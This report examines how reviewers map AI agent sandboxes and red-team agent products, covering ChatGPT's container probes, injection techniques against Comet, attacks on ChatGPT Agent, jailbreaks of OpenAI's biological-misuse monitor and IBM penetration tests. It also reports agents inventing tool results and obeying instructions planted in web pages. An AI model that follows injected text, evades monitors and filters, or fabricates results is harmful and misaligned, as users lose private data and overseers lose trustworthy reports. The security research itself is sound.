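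Willison came across the container.download tool by accident. He had asked ChatGPT to show 20 years of air quality in Los Angeles, and the summary of the model's reasoning mentioned the tool. When he asked what it did, ChatGPT replied that the tool fetched a file from a public web address and saved it in the container. A model can be wrong about its own tools, so he had ChatGPT download a file from a server whose logs he could read. The logs showed a request from an address in Microsoft's Azure cloud, labelled as coming from ChatGPT. The log entry is much stronger evidence than the model's description because the server recorded the request independently of ChatGPT.

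**Shell access.** ChatGPT could now run commands directly in Bash, a standard Linux shell, as well as Python code. Willison also got it to run short programs in JavaScript and nine other languages, including Java, Go and C. He relied on the activity panel, which shows the commands that ran and their output, instead of the model's account in the chat. Bash made the agent more convenient but may not have given an attacker much extra power, because ChatGPT could already run shell commands through Python.

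This result conflicts with Abutbul's list from May, in which shell commands failed. OpenAI may have given Atlas stricter settings than ChatGPT, or changed the sandbox in the months between. Or the model may have refused to run the commands in Abutbul's session. His review is not detailed enough to decide between these explanations.

Ordinary internet connections from programs in ChatGPT's container failed, as Willison correctly recorded, but his tests did not cover every way in which data could leave. His short summary of the experiments, *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment* (2026), went too far in describing general internet access from user code as "entirely blocked". Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a hidden route out of the container that OpenAI did not finish closing until 20 February.

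**A package mirror.** ChatGPT could install software from PyPI and from npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages, even though it had no internet access. In one session it installed a package that draws a talking cow and its dependencies, 41 packages in total. Willison asked ChatGPT to explore its environment and explain how this was possible.

Several environment variables directed the package installers to an internal OpenAI server instead of the public indexes. This package mirror let the sandbox install software without contacting the internet directly. Another variable gave the container's network setting as "caas_packages_only". The same "caas" label appears in the library that Abutbul found in Atlas. He describes the tools as specific to Atlas, but the shared name suggests that both products used some of the same infrastructure.

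The variables also identified the mirror's software as Artifactory, a commercial product for storing and distributing packages. They included addresses for Rust packages and Docker containers, although neither Rust nor Docker was installed. Willison suggested that these addresses might be signs of future features, but they could equally be part of a standard configuration that OpenAI used for several kinds of container.

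They also included a username, "reader", and a password, which ChatGPT's report masked. Cloudflare advises against this practice. The risk may have been small if the account could only download public packages, as its name suggests, but Willison did not report testing what the account was allowed to do.

The restricted download tool could reach public websites that code in the container could not, so an attacker might have used prompt injection to make the agent leak private text by putting it in a web address.

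When Willison tried to make ChatGPT build such an address, the tool returned an error. According to the error message, the address had not appeared in the conversation before, and ChatGPT should first open it with a separate browsing tool. He compared this to a rule in Claude's web-fetching tool, which accepts addresses that the user has entered or that come from search results an attacker can't influence.

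He then tried the browsing tool. It accepted an address with a short piece of added text, but a filter blocked a longer one that contained earlier messages from the chat. Opening an address in the browsing tool makes it eligible for download, so the download tool's protection depends partly on this filter. Willison's two attempts do not show whether the filter responded to the text's length or its content. If it checks only length, a password or login code could be short enough to get through.

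Willison concluded that the design was probably safe, but wondered whether it would withstand "a more aggressive round of attacks from a seasoned security researcher". His evidence supports that caution, because he saw a rule block one obvious kind of leak and a related tool accept a harmless short version.

### How the map changed by August

Seven months later, Willison reported in *Understanding ChatGPT Work* (30 August 2026) that one feature on the January map, installing packages in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, no longer seemed to work. He had found no announcement when the feature arrived, and he complained about the lack of a good changelog when it disappeared. He could say only that OpenAI had added it in the months before 26 January and apparently withdrawn it by 30 August.

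By then OpenAI also offered ChatGPT Work, which paying subscribers could select in a tab beside the ordinary Chat mode. Willison examined the cloud version, whose sandbox differed from Chat's in two ways that matter for security.

| | Chat, January 2026 | Chat, August 2026 | Work in the cloud, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access from code | No direct access | No direct access | Apparently open to every site by default |
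| Package installation | Through an internal mirror | No longer seemed to work | Available |
| Files from other sessions | Not reported | Unavailable | Available |

Users can limit Work's internet access to a list of approved sites, but Willison found that the default appeared to allow everything. Anthropic restricts Claude's equivalent container more tightly, letting it install packages and copy code from GitHub but reach very little else. Open access makes Work more useful, since it can download a project, install what the project needs and connect it to other websites. It also gives an attacker an easy way to send data out after a successful prompt injection.

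Work also keeps files between sessions. Willison had 171 folders from earlier tasks, and new tasks could access all of them. Sessions running at the same time appeared to share one storage volume, so a change made in one was immediately visible in the others, but a local web server started in one session was unreachable from another. Still, an attacker who hijacked one task might be able to read documents from older tasks or leave a misleading file for a later task to open.

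A security team that relied on the January map in August would therefore expect Chat to have a package mirror that no longer seemed to work, and would greatly underestimate what Work could reach. Both modes appear under the name ChatGPT, so a map needs to record the mode and the subscription plan as well as the date.

Two customers who test the same mode on the same day may get different results. IlSoftware.it's *Dentro ChatGPT Work* describes Willison's catalogue of Work's tools, which listed more than 230 operations that the model could request. According to the catalogue, the available tools depend on the session, the user's permissions, and any connected apps and plugins. A reviewer can reduce this uncertainty by running the same tests at regular intervals from accounts with known settings. Without a detailed changelog from the vendor, the results can show that something changed between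 two dates, but often not exactly when or why.

### Neighbouring services and shared files

A sandbox's reach includes every service it can contact. ChatGPT's sandbox, for example, had no access of its own to the public package indexes, but it could send requests to a package mirror that probably did. A mirror needs some route to those indexes, directly or through another server, to supply new packages. The sandbox's isolation therefore depended on how safely the mirror handled requests. The mirror also brought software by unknown authors into a container that might hold the user's private documents.

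OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models under test in a research environment had reached the internet through a package mirror running Artifactory. A reviewer who finds a mirror should therefore list it as part of the attack surface, even if every attempt at a direct connection fails. The disclosure does not show that anyone could have done the same from the ChatGPT product.

Different customers' sandboxes may also share a service. On 8 September 2026 Check Point Research described a flaw that let data pass between ChatGPT accounts through an internal service their containers shared, and OpenAI has since closed that path, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*. By the end of August, Willison had noticed that package installation was no longer available, but he gives no reason for the change. OpenAI might have withdrawn the feature while fixing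 the flaw, though this is a guess.

Some services act for the agent from outside its sandbox. Latent Space reports that the model in Work uses tool calls to operate a managed Chrome browser, which runs alongside Work's virtual machine. Testing the network from code would therefore not show which sites the browser can open. A reviewer has to test the browser separately, just as Willison had to test ChatGPT's download tool separately from its container.

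An agent can also affect what happens outside its sandbox through the files it writes. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), from the security company Pillar, found that agents in four coding products could usually get past their sandboxes by writing something that a trusted program outside later used. A reviewer therefore needs a list of the programs that read the agent's writable folders as well as a list of the folders themselves. Those programs may run with the user's full permissions.

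OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, published in November 2026, explains the default limits on the commands that Codex runs. Commands can change files in the current project, except in a few sensitive folders such as the one that holds Codex's settings. Because programming tools often depend on software stored outside the project, commands can also read most files that the user can read, which can include files containing passwords or access keys. Codex blocks network access by default, partly so that commands cannot upload what they read.

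A reviewer could confirm each of these limits from inside the sandbox and still miss a way around them. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that alters a code-formatting package stored in the project. If the user's editor runs that package on every save, the altered code runs outside the sandbox. To find this risk, the reviewer would also have to check which project files the editor runs automatically.

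## Telling an enforced limit from a refusal or an invention

An inside-out reviewer normally has to work through the model. The model decides whether to run the reviewer's program, and it usually writes the account of what happened. If an agent reports that a folder is blocked, there are at least four possible explanations:

- The model declined to try.
- A filter in the orchestration layer stopped the call.
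- The sandbox's operating system denied access.
- The model ran nothing and invented the result.

The difference matters because an attacker can get past some of these obstacles much more easily than others. The operating system's denial is an enforced limit that holds whatever the model decides. A filter also runs outside the model, but it may miss a request written in an unexpected form. If the model refused the request, it may comply after the attacker rewords it. If the model invented the result, there may be no obstacle at all.

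### Six rules that GPT-4 stated and broke

This confusion dates back to the start of ChatGPT's code tool. *Jailbreaking GPT-4′s code interpreter*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, describes about 20 hours of experiments with an early version. The writer, who did not claim to know much about security, listed six rules that GPT-4's replies consistently described it as following, and then got it to break them.

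| Rule, according to GPT-4 | What the writer found |
|---|---|
| Conversations share no data | A file saved in one conversation was available in the same user's next one |
| No system commands | GPT-4 ran harmless ones, though it sometimes refused |
| Limits on computing resources | GPT-4 could write more than 80 GB of files within minutes |
| Read only in designated folders | It could read almost any file on the system |
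| Write only in those folders | It could write files elsewhere |
| Delete only in those folders | It could delete files elsewhere |

Some real limits existed alongside these rules. Software stopped each Python process after 120 seconds, but GPT-4 could start several processes in one reply and so run code for longer in total. OpenAI had also left out a common program for testing network connections. GPT-4 could use a Python library that did the same job, but the writer never found a way to reach the internet.

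GPT-4 also described a limit that did not exist, claiming that its environment ignored Python's instruction to pause. When the writer persuaded it to try, the program paused for the correct time. GPT-4 still said there must be an error, until the writer demonstrated the result by experiment.

A commenter who said they had worked on the feature replied that the writer had misunderstood where the security boundaries were: "They're not inside the Python interpreter, and they're not in the model." According to the commenter, OpenAI intended users to view files and run code in the sandbox, which held nothing private. Some rules, such as those about folders, were meant to guide the model and discourage it from damaging the machine. Many other behaviours the writer had taken for security measures were unwanted, and OpenAI was trying to make the model more flexible. OpenAI had deliberately blocked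 internet access to protect other people, and it had further controls outside the sandbox that users could not see.

The same commenter explained that files from different conversations could end up on the same disk because OpenAI gave each user only one sandbox. The commenter called this surprising but harmless. Another reader objected that software outside the sandbox might depend on conversations being separate.

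Other readers doubted the evidence itself. One asked how the writer knew that GPT-4 had run the commands rather than made up their output. The answer was that users could open the code and see what it had printed. Another argued that GPT-4 could know nothing about its environment beyond what was in its prompt, so it might have invented the rules. The writer had never seen the prompt and expected at least a third of the claimed rules to be invented.

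That concession weakens the claim that GPT-4 broke OpenAI's rules, because OpenAI may never have set some of them. It affects the findings about what the sandbox allowed much less, and the commenter from the project confirmed the most surprising one, that files could carry over between conversations.

### Proof of escape in OpenAI's bounty rules

OpenAI's bounty rules exclude getting the model to "pretend to be a computer and execute code", which can produce invented results, and running code inside the Python sandbox, which researchers may mistake for an escape. Researchers who think they have run code outside the sandbox must include the output of a command that prints the kernel's name and version. The rules give an example of the output from inside, which has the version number 4.4.0 and a date in January 2016, and say that the username there is "sandbox".

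Willison quoted this passage in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* in November 2024 and called it much more useful than OpenAI's official documentation. The wording was the same in November 2025. OpenAI's newer safety bounty follows the security bounty's rules with several additions, according to SecurityWeek.

In *Prompt Injecting Your Way To Shell*, Figueroa (2024) describes exploring the container after ChatGPT unexpectedly returned a "directory not found" error while helping with a Python project. He listed folders, ran a script and moved files. He then went to Bugcrowd hoping for a reward of up to $20,000 and read that none of this counted as a flaw.

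The kernel check is an imperfect test of escape. gVisor supplies its own version number, so the 2016 date does not mean that OpenAI was using a very old kernel. A different answer could come from the host after a real escape or from a new kind of sandbox. OpenAI has also published the answer expected inside the sandbox, so a model could repeat it without running a command.

A bounty's scope is also poor evidence of whether a limit works. In February 2026 the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors, told OpenAI about a flaw in Codex that let an attacker bypass the sandbox and run code with the user's permissions. OpenAI had reproduced the behaviour by 6 April, but a week later it rejected the report as outside the scope of its bounty.

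### How often agents invent results

The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) defines execution hallucinations as cases where an agent claims to have completed a step it did not perform.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examined recorded runs of 13 agents with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Depending on the model, the agent reported a tool result without having run any tool in 0 to 42.5% of the runs. Much of the problem came from the surrounding software. When a model wrote a tool request and a final answer together, the software accepted the answer and never ran the tool.

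Gurram's rates apply to that software and to older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the same experiment, three people labelled 100 of the runs as correct or incorrect from task descriptions, without seeing the true answers. In eight cases the majority accepted a plausible result that no tool had produced.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied what agents do when a tool really fails. They ran four agents on tasks with files, databases and a local web server, and made one tool fail in each run. The operating system enforced permission restrictions on some files. They then compared each final answer with the correct one.

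| What the tool returned | Correct answer | Honest report of failure | Fabricated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 78.1% | 15.3% |
| Part of the data, with no error | 39.5% | 22.2% | 38.3% |

Agents usually reported a clear denial honestly, but often treated incomplete data as complete. This is especially risky when a reviewer maps a sandbox, because if a tool cuts off a long list of folders, the agent may report that the missing folders do not exist.

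Kaynar and colleagues also tried telling the agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. Fabrication after a permission denial fell from about 15% to 6%. The instruction did not reduce fabrication when the agents received partial data, probably because they had not noticed that anything was missing. A reviewer can easily add such an instruction, but still needs to see the tool's own output.

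These percentages are rates of wrong answers on office-style tasks, so they don't measure how likely an agent is to misreport a security test. But they show that a real denial and a false report can occur in the same run.

### Checks that separate the explanations

One well-designed program can rule out several explanations. The reviewer creates a large file of random data, uploads it and asks the agent to run the program. The program first calculates the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. It then attempts the operation being tested and prints the hash with the exact result or error.

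The reviewer calculates the hash independently. If it matches the agent's answer, code almost certainly ran, because the model could not have guessed the value. The file should be large because a capable model might work through a very short calculation without running code. Printing "Hello, world", as Figueroa's script did, is much weaker evidence because anyone who reads the script can predict its output.

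The table gives the usual pattern for each explanation. It includes a fifth explanation, that the orchestration layer changed the call before the program received it.

| Explanation | Tool log | Hash | Error | Repetition in new sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model declined | No call | Missing | Only the model's explanation | May change with wording |
| A filter stopped the call | A rejected call | Missing | A message specific to the product | Same for the same call, but may change if the call takes another form |
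| The operating system denied access | A call with program output | Correct | A standard system error | Same until the settings change |
| The model invented the result | No call, or output that differs from the report | Missing or wrong | Text that appears only in the chat | Details often change |
| The orchestration layer changed the call | A call, possibly with normal output | Correct, missing or wrong | Often a misleading error, or none | Same for the same text |

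A raw tool log records the call and its output separately from the model's summary. Willison wrote that the model could not fake the entries in ChatGPT's activity panel. But even a genuine log may record only what the model sent, not what the program received.

*Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in 47,828 shell calls that Claude Code and Codex made on developers' Windows machines. Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0% of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text. Some changes removed quotation marks or backslashes, and others cut a command short. When a change affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without a reported error in 80.7% of cases.

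Analysts who read only the logs can easily blame the model for failures caused by the software between the model and the receiving program. Judgements based on the recorded runs attributed 95.1% of the failures to the model, although that software had caused more than half. Yang and colleagues therefore replaced the receiving program with one that reports its input and executes nothing. A reviewer can do something similar by having the test program print the input it receives.

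Linux gives different errors for a file that does not exist and a file that the user is not allowed to open. The blogger pncnmnp describes asking ChatGPT to list the file through which Linux programs normally read the kernel's log. The error was "No such file or directory", which meant that gVisor had left the file out. An agent that summarised this as "access blocked" would have given the wrong explanation.

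Even a real permission error may not indicate a firm limit, because the program may be able to change the permission. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents unlock files that had been closed to them, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. An attacker who controlled the program could also have unlocked the files, so a reviewer who gets a permission error should check whether the program can remove the restriction.

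The error from ChatGPT's download tool suggests a filter, because an operating system would not normally have a record of which web addresses had appeared in the conversation. Willison got the wording from ChatGPT rather than from a raw log, so the evidence for the exact message is weaker than for the commands in the activity panel.

For a network test, the reviewer can give each attempt a different address on their own server. If a request arrives at that address, the connection worked, regardless of the model's output. Willison used this method to confirm that ChatGPT's download tool connected to his server. If no request arrives, any explanation in the table could be correct, and the reviewer needs the hash and the error to find out whether the program tried to connect.

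Repeating a test helps separate lasting limits from temporary faults. In the experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, retries after a permission denial always failed, while retries after a timeout were designed to succeed about half the time. The reviewer should start new conversations so that an earlier refusal does not influence the next answer. A new conversation may still use the old sandbox, as the 2023 experiments showed, so leftover files can affect the result.

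Failure to reproduce a result does not prove that the model invented it. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes reporting a ChatGPT reply that appeared to contain another person's medical data. A reviewer first closed the report as "Not reproducible", but OpenAI later confirmed an underlying fault that "occurred only in narrow conditions", fixed it and paid $2,000.

Parts of Uzonyi's account state that the data belonged to another user, but OpenAI did not confirm this or that the data was real. An outsider normally cannot tell, because a convincing invention can look the same as a real record in the chat. Someone has to compare the text with the company's records.

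### How much ten failures prove

A reviewer without logs or program output may have to rely on repeated requests. Suppose that either an enforced limit stops every attempt to open a folder, or the only obstacle is a refusal that stops 70% of differently worded requests. The reviewer tries ten wordings, and all ten fail. If the attempts are independent, the probability of this result under the refusal explanation is

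0.7<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.028.

Under the enforced-limit explanation the probability is 1. If the reviewer considered the two explanations equally likely beforehand, the probability of an enforced limit is now

1 / (1 + 0.028) ≈ 0.97.

Ten failures are weaker evidence of an enforced limit than they seem, because the attempts are rarely independent. The model may treat ten wordings as the same request, or repeat its first refusal because that refusal is still in the conversation. If the model is refusing, ten failures in a row are then more likely than they would be with independent attempts.

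| Relationship between the ten attempts | Probability of ten failures from refusal alone | Probability of an enforced limit, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| All are independent | 0.028 | 97% |
| There is a one-in-five chance that the model refuses every wording, and otherwise they are independent | 0.223 | 82% |
| They amount to three independent requests | 0.343 | 74% |
| One decision by the model determines all ten | 0.700 | 59% |

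More attempts may not settle whether a limit is enforced. If there is a one-in-five chance that the model refuses every possible wording, even a thousand failed attempts cannot raise the probability of an enforced limit above about 83%. The probability also depends on the assumed refusal rate. With ten independent attempts, raising that rate to 90% lowers the probability from 97% to 74%.

The calculation also leaves out invention. A model that mistakenly treats a folder as inaccessible could report ten failures without running anything. Including that possibility further lowers the probability of an enforced limit.

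Varying the task helps more than rephrasing the request. The reviewer could use separate conversations to ask for different kinds of ordinary work that happen to need the same folder. The reviewer could also put the operation being tested in a program with several permitted operations, as an automated probe does. If the program prints results for the permitted operations and a system error for the one being tested, the model did not refuse the whole program.

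If the agent returns verified contents from the folder that it could not have guessed, no limit completely blocked access to those contents in that session, even if every earlier attempt failed. Something other than a complete block must explain those failures.

### The blocked operations in Atlas

Abutbul attributes the blocked operations in Atlas to "system-level blocking". Without his test output, the evidence for an enforced limit is much stronger for some entries on the list than for others.

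The failed web request has the most support from other sources. The commenter who worked on ChatGPT's first code tool described the lack of internet access as deliberate, and ordinary connections from code also failed when Willison tested ChatGPT in January 2026, so an enforced limit is likely in Atlas too. A log from Abutbul's own server would have confirmed that no request arrived, and the exact error might have shown whether the address lookup or the connection failed.

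It is more doubtful that the four system folders were completely blocked. One of them normally holds settings that many Linux programs need, such as the time zone and the list of users, so a complete ban on reading it would probably break those programs. The operating system may have denied access to only some of the files, or the model may have declined to open the folder. Abutbul could have distinguished between these explanations by having a program try to open one harmless file there and print the error code.

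A shell command may also have run but sent its output somewhere else. The Python function that Abutbul names returns a number, with zero meaning success. The command's text output travels separately, and older versions of the software behind Jupyter do not display it in the notebook. A reviewer who expected a list of files and saw none could think the command was blocked. The returned number would help the reviewer tell whether it ran.

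Willison gives strong evidence that shell commands ran in ChatGPT's container, but it does not show that Abutbul was wrong about Atlas, a different product that Abutbul described months later.

The entry on gaining higher privileges names no operation that Abutbul attempted, so none of the checks can be applied to it. OpenAI has retired Atlas, so only output saved from the original sessions could show which of the listed operations the system really blocked.

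## Reviews done with the developer's help

A developer can settle questions that an outsider has to leave open. It can show a reviewer the sandbox's settings, supply the server's logs, or turn off one safeguard so that the reviewer can test another. In four reviews from 2025, developers gave help that ranged from early access to full source code. Some findings depended on that help. Others were flaws that an outsider could have found with more time, and an outsider did find such flaws in one of the products.

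### Comet before its launch

Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test the AI features of its Comet browser before releasing it. Trail of Bits did the testing in April 2025 and published an account of it, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, in February 2026.

The auditors began with a threat model that had two trust zones. The user's machine held browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers held the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools for fetching web pages, controlling the browser and searching the user's history moved data between the zones. An attacker who could influence the assistant might therefore use those tools to take private data from any site where the user was logged in.

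In the tests, the attacker only had to control a web page that the user asked Comet to summarise. The auditors found four techniques that made Comet follow instructions written on the page.

| Technique | What the attacker's text pretended to be |
|---|---|
| Summarisation instructions | Steps needed to summarise the page |
| Fake security mechanism | A captcha or similar check that the agent had to complete |
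| Fake system instructions | Instructions from the system that runs the agent |
| Fake user request | A message from the user |

They built five exploits from these techniques, and each one sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server. In most of them, the assistant opened an address on the attacker's site that redirected it to the user's Gmail account, and it then handled the messages as if they were part of the page. Another exploit used a fake message from the user to authorise the assistant to share private information, then a second page with instructions on what to collect.

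One exploit, a fake system warning, worked only with spelling mistakes the auditors had made by accident. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant identified the warning as fraudulent. A reviewer who had tried only the correct version might have concluded that Comet could resist such warnings. Trail of Bits does not report how many times it tried each version, so chance may explain part of the difference.

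Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, says the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". The published account does not describe the fixes or report a retest. One of its five recommendations is to keep system instructions, user input and outside content at separate levels of trust.

Perplexity had not fully achieved that separation by 25 July 2025, when engineers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, found the same kind of flaw in Comet without Perplexity's help. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib report in *Agentic Browser Security* that Comet gave the model text from the page without distinguishing it from the user's request. In their demonstration, instructions hidden in a Reddit comment made the assistant collect the user's email address and a one-time login code, then post both in a reply. An attacker could have used the address and code to take over the user's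 Perplexity account.

Perplexity introduced a first fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was gone, but after publishing its report on 20 August, Brave found that this kind of attack could still work. Perplexity had not removed the underlying weakness, though it may have blocked all five of the auditors' exploits.

Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (2025) describes another attack found by outsiders, in which the security company LayerX put instructions for Comet in a web link. The instructions directed the assistant to the user's connected services, such as email and calendar.

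Attackers have used similar techniques on real websites. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 32,187 test pages around injections from pages that a deployed browser agent had read over about a year. Because fake policy updates and fake verification requests were frequent, the researchers added both to their list of attack types. The audit's exploits had used the same two disguises. Several of the researchers, including Polley, work at Perplexity. An outsider can show that an injection works on a test page, but only a company with access to its agent's traffic can count the injections the agent encounters in ordinary use.

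Chen and colleagues also show why blocking a fixed list of attacks is not enough. Some injections succeeded in only a few per cent of tasks at first, but success rates reached up to 95% after an automated attacker revised them in response to the agent's behaviour.

### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. The product combined a remote browser, a terminal for running code and connections to services such as Google Drive. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system was built, and the team later attacked the released version. OpenAI does not mention giving CAISI source code or server logs.

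The team found two traditional security flaws. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user was logged in. At first CAISI thought OpenAI's other protections made both flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined the flaws with a prompt injection that hijacked the agent, and this attack succeeded about half the time. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

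A 50% success rate is dangerous because an attacker can try many targets. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success against ten users is

1 − 0.5<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.999.

The high rate also makes a fix easier to check. If the attack still worked half the time, the chance of ten failures in a row would be only about 0.1%. OpenAI does not report how many attempts CAISI made or whether it tested the fix.

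OpenAI's own launch tests could not have revealed these flaws because, as OpenAI notes, they measured only the model's behaviour. CAISI's attack also depended on flaws in the software around the model. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that, when using a text browser, the model ignored 99.5% of hostile or irrelevant instructions in artificial web pages. In a harder test with the visual browser, it resisted 67% of attacks that required it to fetch private data.

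It is unclear whether CAISI needed inside knowledge. Early access gave the team a head start, but the product it attacked was available to customers. Outsiders have since found conventional flaws in other OpenAI agent products. In 2026, Zenity Labs reported that one link could make ChatGPT Agent Builder create an agent that an attacker controlled, that had an employee's access, and that ran with the approval steps turned off. The Hacker News calls the flaw cross-site request forgery, a long-known type in which a link makes a logged-in user's browser send an unintended request. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) reports that another company, Radware, found a flaw in OpenAI's Deep Research agent that could expose users' Gmail data.

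CAISI's working relationship with OpenAI may have helped more after CAISI found the flaws than before. Its team could keep studying two apparently harmless problems until it found a way to combine them into an attack. An outsider who reported them separately might have had the reports rejected and moved on. Even the combined attack would have been a borderline case under the 50% threshold of OpenAI's later safety bounty.

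### OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) worked on a different threat, in which the user is the attacker and wants help making a biological weapon. From May 2025 it tested the safeguards OpenAI was preparing for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that get around the safeguards for many harmful requests.

ChatGPT Agent had several layers of protection. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier checked whether each user message, tool call or final answer concerned biology. If one did, a second model, the monitor, reasoned about the content and determined whether the user could see it. OpenAI also reviewed suspicious conversations and banned users who sought help with biological weapons.

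OpenAI gave AISI unusually deep access to this system:

- prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public
- versions of the model with some of its restrictions removed
- OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse
- the monitor's written reasoning
- tests with selected safeguards turned off
- accounts that the automatic banning system would not close

An ordinary user may not know which layer stopped a request, but AISI could test the layers separately and read the monitor's explanation for flagging an attack. It could then change the part that triggered the flag and try again without losing its account. The AISI and OpenAI teams met roughly once a week, and OpenAI built custom test configurations in response to the results.

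OpenAI reported in July that AISI had found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and repair. Testers could reproduce all seven in early versions of ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI patched them. By September, AISI had produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product's engineering or how it enforced policy, and to others by retraining its classifiers. AISI also found configuration errors that let harmful content enter or leave the product without moderation.

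FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested the same product for 40 hours and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some layers of defence but not all. Sixteen people with doctorates relevant to biosafety also tested a pre-release version through the ordinary web interface and made 179 submissions. Sixteen of the submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and OpenAI either patched the problem or decided that its policy allowed the content. AISI's results appear stronger, but it also had several months and different aims, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from inside access.

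OpenAI says that real attackers would not have AISI's tools, information or protection from bans, and that some of the failures would be "much more difficult" for them to find. OpenAI has an interest in making that argument, but the access AISI had supports it. An attacker who cannot see the monitor's reasoning has to learn from blocked answers, and each attempt may lead to a ban. By the end of the work, AISI's attempts to develop attacks on the full system had triggered many moderation flags, so an outsider doing the same would probably have had several accounts banned.

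An attacker could still spread the work over many accounts, a possibility that OpenAI's own threat model includes. Inside knowledge also seemed unnecessary for finding the configuration errors, because a user could notice that harmful content had not been blocked. AISI later said it could bypass safeguards in every system it had tested, according to Computer Weekly. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models.

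### IBM's two penetration tests

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two such tests that their team at IBM Research carried out on proprietary agents in 2025. They do not name the products or say whether IBM made them.

**An assistant for fixing bugs.** The first agent worked on GitHub, a website where developers store code and discuss problems in public "issues". When a project's owner tagged an issue, the agent read it, searched a copy of the code and suggested a fix. The testers received the application's code, a diagram of its infrastructure and a separate copy of the system to attack.

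The review covered one attacker who could only open issues and comment on them, and another who could also change a project's code. Even the weaker attacker could compromise the agent, because the agent often trusted the text of an issue when it contradicted the code. A false error report could lead the agent to propose a harmful repair. The attacker could also include instructions that the project's owner would not see, by using formatting that GitHub does not display but the agent reads.

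The development team had treated the owner's tag as consent to anything the agent did, but an owner cannot knowingly approve instructions they cannot see. Trail of Bits also got past human approval for system commands in three agent platforms, so this weakness is not limited to one product.

The agent's command filter also failed. It permitted a list of apparently safe commands and banned some of their options, but several of these commands had lesser-known features that could run other programs, and the filter missed them. The filter also skipped its check for forbidden commands when a command matched the permitted list, so an attacker could attach a forbidden command to a permitted one.

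Once the testers could run their own programs, the container did little to stop them. They connected it to a server outside the company and found that it had access to internal storage with copies of other customers' code. An attack that began with one public comment could therefore expose unrelated projects.

**A platform for building agents.** The second product let customers build chatbots and give them tools. The testers assumed that the attacker was a customer trying to reach beyond their own agent. Customers could run Python through the model or write custom tools. When the testers asked the model for code that would open a connection to an outside machine, it identified the code as possibly unsafe but still ran it. A debugging page ran custom tools without going through the model, so a refusal by the model would not have protected the platform.

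This container allowed unrestricted outgoing connections and filtered few system calls. It held certificates and the addresses of internal services. It also held some data from earlier runs, so one customer might have been able to read files left by another. Eykholt and colleagues reported the flaws to the people responsible but do not say what was fixed. They recommend treating all code an agent runs as untrusted and limiting its network access to approved addresses.

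Eykholt and colleagues say in a footnote about the first test that access to the code sped up their work but was not required, because a determined attacker could have worked out similar information from the agent's behaviour. They did not test this by giving another team only a customer's access, but it is plausible for most of their findings. The agent was open to the public and gave detailed feedback even when an injection failed, so an attacker could have practised on a project of their own before choosing a target.

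### Which findings needed inside knowledge

In principle, an outsider could have found most of the individual flaws reported in the four reviews. The table separates what the reviewers' access contributed from what an outsider could have done.

| Finding | What inside access contributed | Outsider's route |
|---|---|---|
| Comet obeyed text on web pages | A test before launch | Brave found the same kind of flaw after launch |
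| Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent became a working attack | An early look at the design | Longer testing of the released product, probably |
| Universal jailbreaks got past OpenAI's monitor | The monitor's reasoning and freedom from bans | Many more attempts, at the risk of losing accounts |
| The GitHub assistant's command filter had gaps | The filter's code | Trial and error in the attacker's own project |
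| The agent-building platform had weak isolation | Possibly very little | Running code as a customer |
| IBM's attacks raised no alarm | The developers' account of their monitoring | None that would give a reliable answer |

Inside access probably saves much more time in some reviews than in others. To test a command filter from outside, a reviewer has to guess which commands it permits and try their features one at a time. A reviewer with the code can read the list and look up each command in its manual. For Comet, a reviewer needed only a web page and a request for a summary, so the source code would have saved little time.

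The last row is different because an outsider cannot see whether an attack has set off an alarm. In IBM's tests, the development teams relied on cloud monitoring designed for conventional applications. It did not flag the attacks because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service instead of an outside address. An outsider might notice that nobody had closed the connection, but could not tell whether the operators had missed the attack or were watching it.

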